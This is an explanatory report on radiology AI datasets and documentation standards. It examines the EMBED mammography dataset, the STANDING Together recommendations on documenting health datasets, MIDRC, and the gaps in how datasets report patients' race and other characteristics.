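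Kahn gave a positive assessment of the field in September 2026 in AuntMinnieEurope's *Charles Kahn on AI Advances in Radiology Publishing* (2026), which describes large improvements in the rigour and reproducibility of radiology AI research. As editor he sees many manuscripts that never reach print, so he can notice changes that reviews of published papers miss, but he also has an interest in the success of a journal and a checklist that he helped to create. In a 2025 talk, *Guiding the Future of AI Science in Radiology*, though, he urged researchers to catch faults such as data leakage before publication. Leakage makes a model look better than it is by letting information from the test data into training, for example when both sets include scans of the same patient.

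The journal could make two changes with little effort. It could give subgroup results their own line in CLAIM, so that reviewers and later studies could count them, and it could check a sample of completed forms against the papers. Neither change would help if the people who built a dataset never recorded details such as race or type of hospital, because authors then can't report results by group even when a reviewer asks for them.

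## Making imaging datasets more diverse and better documented

Gichoya has worked on the diversity and documentation of imaging datasets mainly through research. She helped build a large mammography dataset at Emory and co-wrote international recommendations on documentation, a review of mammography datasets and a guide to sources of bias. Her clearest society role in this area was a seat on the RSNA/ACR subcommittee for common data elements, which are standard definitions that help hospitals combine their data.

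### The Emory breast imaging dataset

The Emory Breast Imaging Dataset (EMBED) contains 3.4 million images, with Black and White women equally represented, according to *EMory BrEast Imaging Dataset (EMBED)*, its entry on AWS, the cloud service that hosts the open release. The images come from women aged 18 or over who had mammograms at two community hospitals, one inner-city hospital and one private academic centre, according to the dataset card in RSNA's ATLAS catalogue, *EMory BrEast imaging Dataset (EMBED)* (Jeong, Vey and colleagues, 2023). The EMBED paper appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in January 2023. Gichoya is fifteenth of the 16 authors, and Trivedi, her co-director at the HITI Lab, is last. The project was laboratory research, although Gichoya already ran the journal's trainee board.

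Radiologists had circled suspicious areas while reading the scans, and the lab mapped those circles onto the original images. AWS lists 60,000 annotated lesions, linked to the radiologist's description and to pathology results. A developer can therefore train a model to find cancer confirmed by pathology, which is better than training it to copy a radiologist's suspicions.

*Emory Breast Imaging Dataset (EMBED) v2* (Isaac, Brown-Mulry and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of the dataset that adds ultrasound and MRI scans. Gichoya co-authored the paper, which was presented at SIIM's annual meeting. The paper reports that more than 300 institutions use EMBED and that developers have trained or tested several FDA-cleared models on it.

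| | Original dataset | Open release | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2013–2020 | 2013–2020 | 2013–2024 |
| Patients | 116,177 | 22,382 | 260,815 |
| Exams | 383,421 | 76,373 | 1,090,637 |
| Black patients | Same share as White | 40% | 40% |
| White patients | Same share as Black | 40% | 28% |

Version 2 no longer has equal numbers of Black and White patients. Nearly a third of its patients are of other races or have no recorded race.

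The open release covers about a fifth of the original dataset. The lab's page *What are the terms of use for EMBED Open Data?* limits it to non-commercial research at academic and other non-profit institutions. Users may not share the data or release models trained on the data. These terms help protect patients, but they also prevent hospitals from obtaining such models and testing them on their own patients. Isaac and colleagues plan to make part of version 2 available for commercial use.

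Hospitals store scans as DICOM files, which combine an image with metadata such as the scanner's manufacturer and which side of the body was scanned. Gichoya has pointed out that converting these files to ordinary image formats discards the metadata. Someone who receives only the images can't check whether a model does worse on one manufacturer's scanners. Careless conversion can also alter the image, because scanners differ in how they translate stored values into shades of grey. Jeong and colleagues had to adjust for this difference between GE and Hologic machines. The open release keeps the DICOM files and adds a table of their metadata.

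Metadata can be wrong even when a dataset retains them. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* examined a large British mammography collection and found 7,134 images that showed an implant or medical device. Only 40.9% of these images carried the tag for a breast implant. Some of the others may have shown different devices, but the researchers concluded that hospitals use the tag inconsistently.

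### What one health system cannot represent

EMBED is racially diverse, but all its patients came from one health system in Georgia. It cannot represent women who never had a mammogram, or countries with different screening programmes and equipment. Hologic machines account for 92% of the open release, so a good average result on EMBED is weak evidence of good performance on other scanners.

Some racial groups are also too small for precise testing. About 6.5% of patients in the open release, or roughly 1,450 people, are Asian. In version 2, about 2.5% of patients had a confirmed cancer. If the same rate applies to Asian patients in the open release, about 37 of them had cancer. If a model found 80% of those cancers, the margin of error on that percentage would be about 13 percentage points. The same calculation for Black patients gives about 227 cancers and a margin of about five points.

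Even so, EMBED allows comparisons that many datasets do not. RSNA released 54,706 screening mammograms for a 2022 competition, but *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) notes that they came without patients' race or ethnicity, so competitors could not compare results by race.

### The STANDING Together recommendations

STANDING Together is an international project on how to document health datasets and use them fairly. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2024) presents its 29 recommendations. Gichoya is 38th of the 50 authors and was not in the working group that oversaw the project. Her seat on SIIM's board appears only among her declared interests, so the paper is not evidence of SIIM policy.

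The team drafted 30 items from existing guidelines and a survey of experts. It then held three rounds of online voting, which 194, 106 and 71 people completed; the third covered only one late addition. The fourth vote took place at a two-day meeting in Birmingham, England, in June 2023. The 26 participants discussed each item and kept those that at least 70% supported, removing three and adding one. The team also consulted the public, interviewed 28 experts and took advice from 34 people in 14 countries.

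Alderman and colleagues report input from more than 350 people in 58 countries, but far fewer took part in the decisions. In some of those countries, people only read a draft on the website, and the voters came from 25. Removing an item in an online round required the support of 75% of voters, and no item met that threshold, so all removals happened at the Birmingham meeting. Its participants and the working group together represented only nine countries.

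Eighteen of the recommendations are for people who build datasets, who should explain in plain language where the data came from, why they collected it, who funded the work and what patients were told. They should list the groups in the data and any known to be missing, explain how they recorded traits such as race, and give the share of patients marked "unknown" or "other". They should also describe missing data, possible errors in the labels, privacy measures and any part patients played in the project.

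The other eleven are for people who use the data. Before testing a breast cancer model, for example, the company developing it should decide which groups might get worse results. It should check that the data include them, then report the model's performance for each group with a measure of uncertainty. It should also look for unexpected gaps and plan how to manage any remaining risk. If it adjusted the model to make results more equal, it should explain how. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse such adjustments, because researchers still disagree about their validity.

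Privacy limits how much a dataset's builders can disclose. A rare combination of traits can identify a patient, especially if someone links two datasets, and in some countries a person could face prison or execution if data revealed their sexual orientation. Under the recommendations, builders can publish totals for a group when individual entries would be dangerous. Outsiders can then see that the group is present, but they can't calculate how well a model works for it. If builders merge small groups into "other", outsiders can't tell that those groups are present either.

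Controlled access is a reasonable compromise. EMBED gives approved researchers each patient's race, but removes names and other identifiers and shifts the dates by a fixed amount for each patient. Controlled access would not be enough for traits that could put someone in danger if revealed, because approved researchers could still leak or misuse the data.

### How well EMBED meets the recommendations

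RSNA's card and Emory-HITI's *EMBED Open Data*, the lab's guide for users, answer many of the main questions but leave important gaps.

| Subject | What the two documents provide | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Source and selection | Four hospitals, 2013–2020, women aged 18 or over | How the lab chose the patients in the open release |
| Groups | 40% Black, 40% White, 6.5% Asian; 5.6% Hispanic | The race of the other 13.5%, or how many are "unknown" |
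| Recording of race | A race and an ethnicity field | Whether patients reported their own race |
| Missing data | Some outside pathology results; unclear links for about 20% of lesions | Whether some groups have more missing data |
| Equipment | Shares for three manufacturers | Whether different groups had different scanners |
| Labels | Who entered the findings and pathology results; known types of error | How often errors occur |
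| Consent and privacy | Ethics approval, waiver of consent, removal of identifiers | What patients were told about research use |
| Patient participation | Nothing | Whether patients helped to plan the dataset |

The missing pathology results could seriously distort evaluations of a model. If uninsured women more often have their biopsies outside Emory, their cancers would be more likely to be missing from the data, and a model that correctly flagged them would appear to have raised false alarms. The lab could check for this because EMBED records insurance status. Version 2 should reduce the problem because its team compared outcomes with Georgia's cancer registry.

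The fields for race are easier to fix. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction* and *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, two studies that used EMBED, both describe race as self-reported. Emory-HITI defines the field only as "Patient Race" and could add that detail in a few words. RSNA's card omits the racial breakdown, although diversity is the dataset's main selling point.

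Emory-HITI's figure of 22,382 patients in the open release is probably wrong or out of date. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* gives 23,253 patients for the same 480,323 images, and the mammographic density study still had 23,057 even after excluding some.

Elsewhere the guide is very useful. It explains, for instance, that matching findings to images by exam number alone will attach a cancer in the left breast to images of both breasts. A model trained on these data would then learn from healthy breasts labelled as cancerous. Emory-HITI gives the correct rule for matching findings to images of each breast.

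Users often discover such problems only after a dataset is released. *In the Picture* (2025), which Gichoya co-wrote, proposes a "living review" to which researchers keep adding information about a dataset, including errors and shortcuts they find. The review would be a good place to record the conflicting patient counts, if someone has the time and money to keep it current.

### Few mammography datasets record race

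EMBED is unusual in recording race. In *Diversity, inclusivity and traceability of mammography datasets*, Laws, Palmer and colleagues (2024) found 254 datasets that researchers had used to develop AI. Only 32 reported race or ethnicity. Seventy-six reported whether patients were female or male, but only one of those specified whether this meant sex or gender. Most of the datasets came from Europe, East Asia and North America. The paper's co-authors included Gichoya, Trivedi and several people who led STANDING Together.

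Outsiders would struggle to trace most of these data to their source. Private owners held 190 datasets, barriers prevented access to another 36, and other researchers could obtain and inspect only the remaining 28 (11%). A private dataset may have better internal records than its public description suggests, but patients and hospitals can't benefit from records that only the owner sees.

*Corrigendum to "Diversity, inclusivity and traceability of mammography datasets"* (2025), issued in July, corrects the original paper's reporting of one dataset. It raises the number of datasets that report race or ethnicity from 32 to 33, and the number that report sex or gender from 76 to 77. The counts for consent and for data from screening programmes also rise by one. The conclusions are unaffected, since almost nine in ten datasets still don't report race or ethnicity.

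### Bias from data collection to clinical use

Good documentation can reveal only some kinds of bias. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023), on which Gichoya is third of 12 authors, lists 29 sources of bias. It divides work on medical imaging AI into five steps: collecting data, preparing and labelling them, building a model, testing it and putting it to use. Nine of the 29 sources arise mainly in data collection.

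Some of these problems are easy to introduce by accident. A team might leave out X-rays from portable machines because the images look different. Hospitals tend to use those machines for the sickest patients, so the team would also remove many severe cases. A model might also be trained to predict who needs intensive care from records of who was admitted. If the hospital had unfairly turned some patients away, the model would learn to predict that similar patients don't need intensive care. A description of the X-ray collection could reveal the first problem, but finding the second would require examining the hospital's admission decisions.

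The list came from a working group at the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a collection of medical images funded by the US National Institutes of Health and backed by radiology societies. MIDRC began with COVID-19. It seeks images from rural hospitals, small health systems and community hospitals, which other collections often miss, to provide a range of sources that a dataset from one health system cannot. By April 2023 it had gathered more than 150,000 imaging studies, mostly chest X-rays and CT scans, and researchers could freely download over 100,000 of them.

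Gichoya took part in MIDRC as a researcher. Alderman and colleagues list its federal grant among her sources of support, and Emory University School of Medicine's *Judy Gichoya* includes a study she co-wrote on how well MIDRC's patients represent the wider population. She was also first author of the guest editorial for a special section on global health, bias and diversity in the *Journal of Medical Imaging*, in the same issue as the Drukker paper.

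### Common data elements

Datasets from different hospitals are hard to combine if each records the same fact differently. Emory-HITI, for example, uses the number 3 for a breast that radiologists call "heterogeneously dense". Another hospital might use the letter C or write out the words. A common data element defines a question and its permitted answers, so that software can recognise all three entries as the same answer.

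RSNA and the ACR develop these definitions for radiology together, and their steering subcommittee oversees the work. Gichoya was a member of the subcommittee in 2022, but the listing does not connect her with any particular definition. Emory also includes a 2024 SIIM survey of open-source tools for preparing image data among her publications. She co-chaired SIIM's research committee in 2022, though the survey may not have come from that role.

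Standard definitions work better for breast density than for race. Alderman and colleagues point out that racial categories differ between countries and that caste or tribe may matter more in some places. Forcing every hospital to use American categories would make the data easier to combine but could hide the groups most at risk. Hospitals can avoid hiding these groups by keeping the original answer alongside the standard category.

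### Whether anyone has adopted the recommendations

Official bodies have recognised STANDING Together, but there is little evidence that they require it. Britain's medicines regulator includes the project in its plan for medical AI as a way to identify bias. Laws and Cockburn (2025) add in *Data Fit for Health Equity* that Australia's medical products regulator and the UK Medical Research Council have acknowledged the recommendations. Laws and Cockburn also say that adoption needs more work and that users lack practical tools. Laws helped write the recommendations and would have good reason to report wider use if she knew of it.

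Editors from *Nature Medicine*, *The Lancet Digital Health* and *NEJM AI* co-wrote the recommendations. That could help with adoption, but it does not change their journals' rules. Laws and Cockburn do not name any journal that requires authors to follow the recommendations, or any company that follows them.

Manufacturers' disclosure remains poor. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* reports that only 3.6% of regulatory files for AI devices listed by the FDA disclose race or ethnicity, and that fewer than 1% give socioeconomic information. These figures show how little companies disclose when regulators don't require it. The ACR parameter has the same weakness because its disclosure clauses are voluntary. Many of the devices predate the STANDING Together recommendations, so the figures can't show whether those recommendations have failed.

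Progress will be hard to measure because Alderman and colleagues want a written reflection on each item instead of a yes or no, to discourage people from ticking boxes without thinking. Researchers could measure compliance with CLAIM because it is a checklist, but written reflections would be much harder to score. Putting a short table of patient numbers and missing data beside the reflections would give researchers something to count.

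Cost is a fair objection to requiring all 18 documentation items, especially for small teams. Consulting patients and assessing privacy risks take time and money, and Alderman and colleagues ask funders to pay for such work. Cost is a much weaker objection to requiring basic patient counts, because a team that already has patients' records can count how many patients belong to each group and how many have no race recorded. Regulators and journals could reasonably require those figures now.
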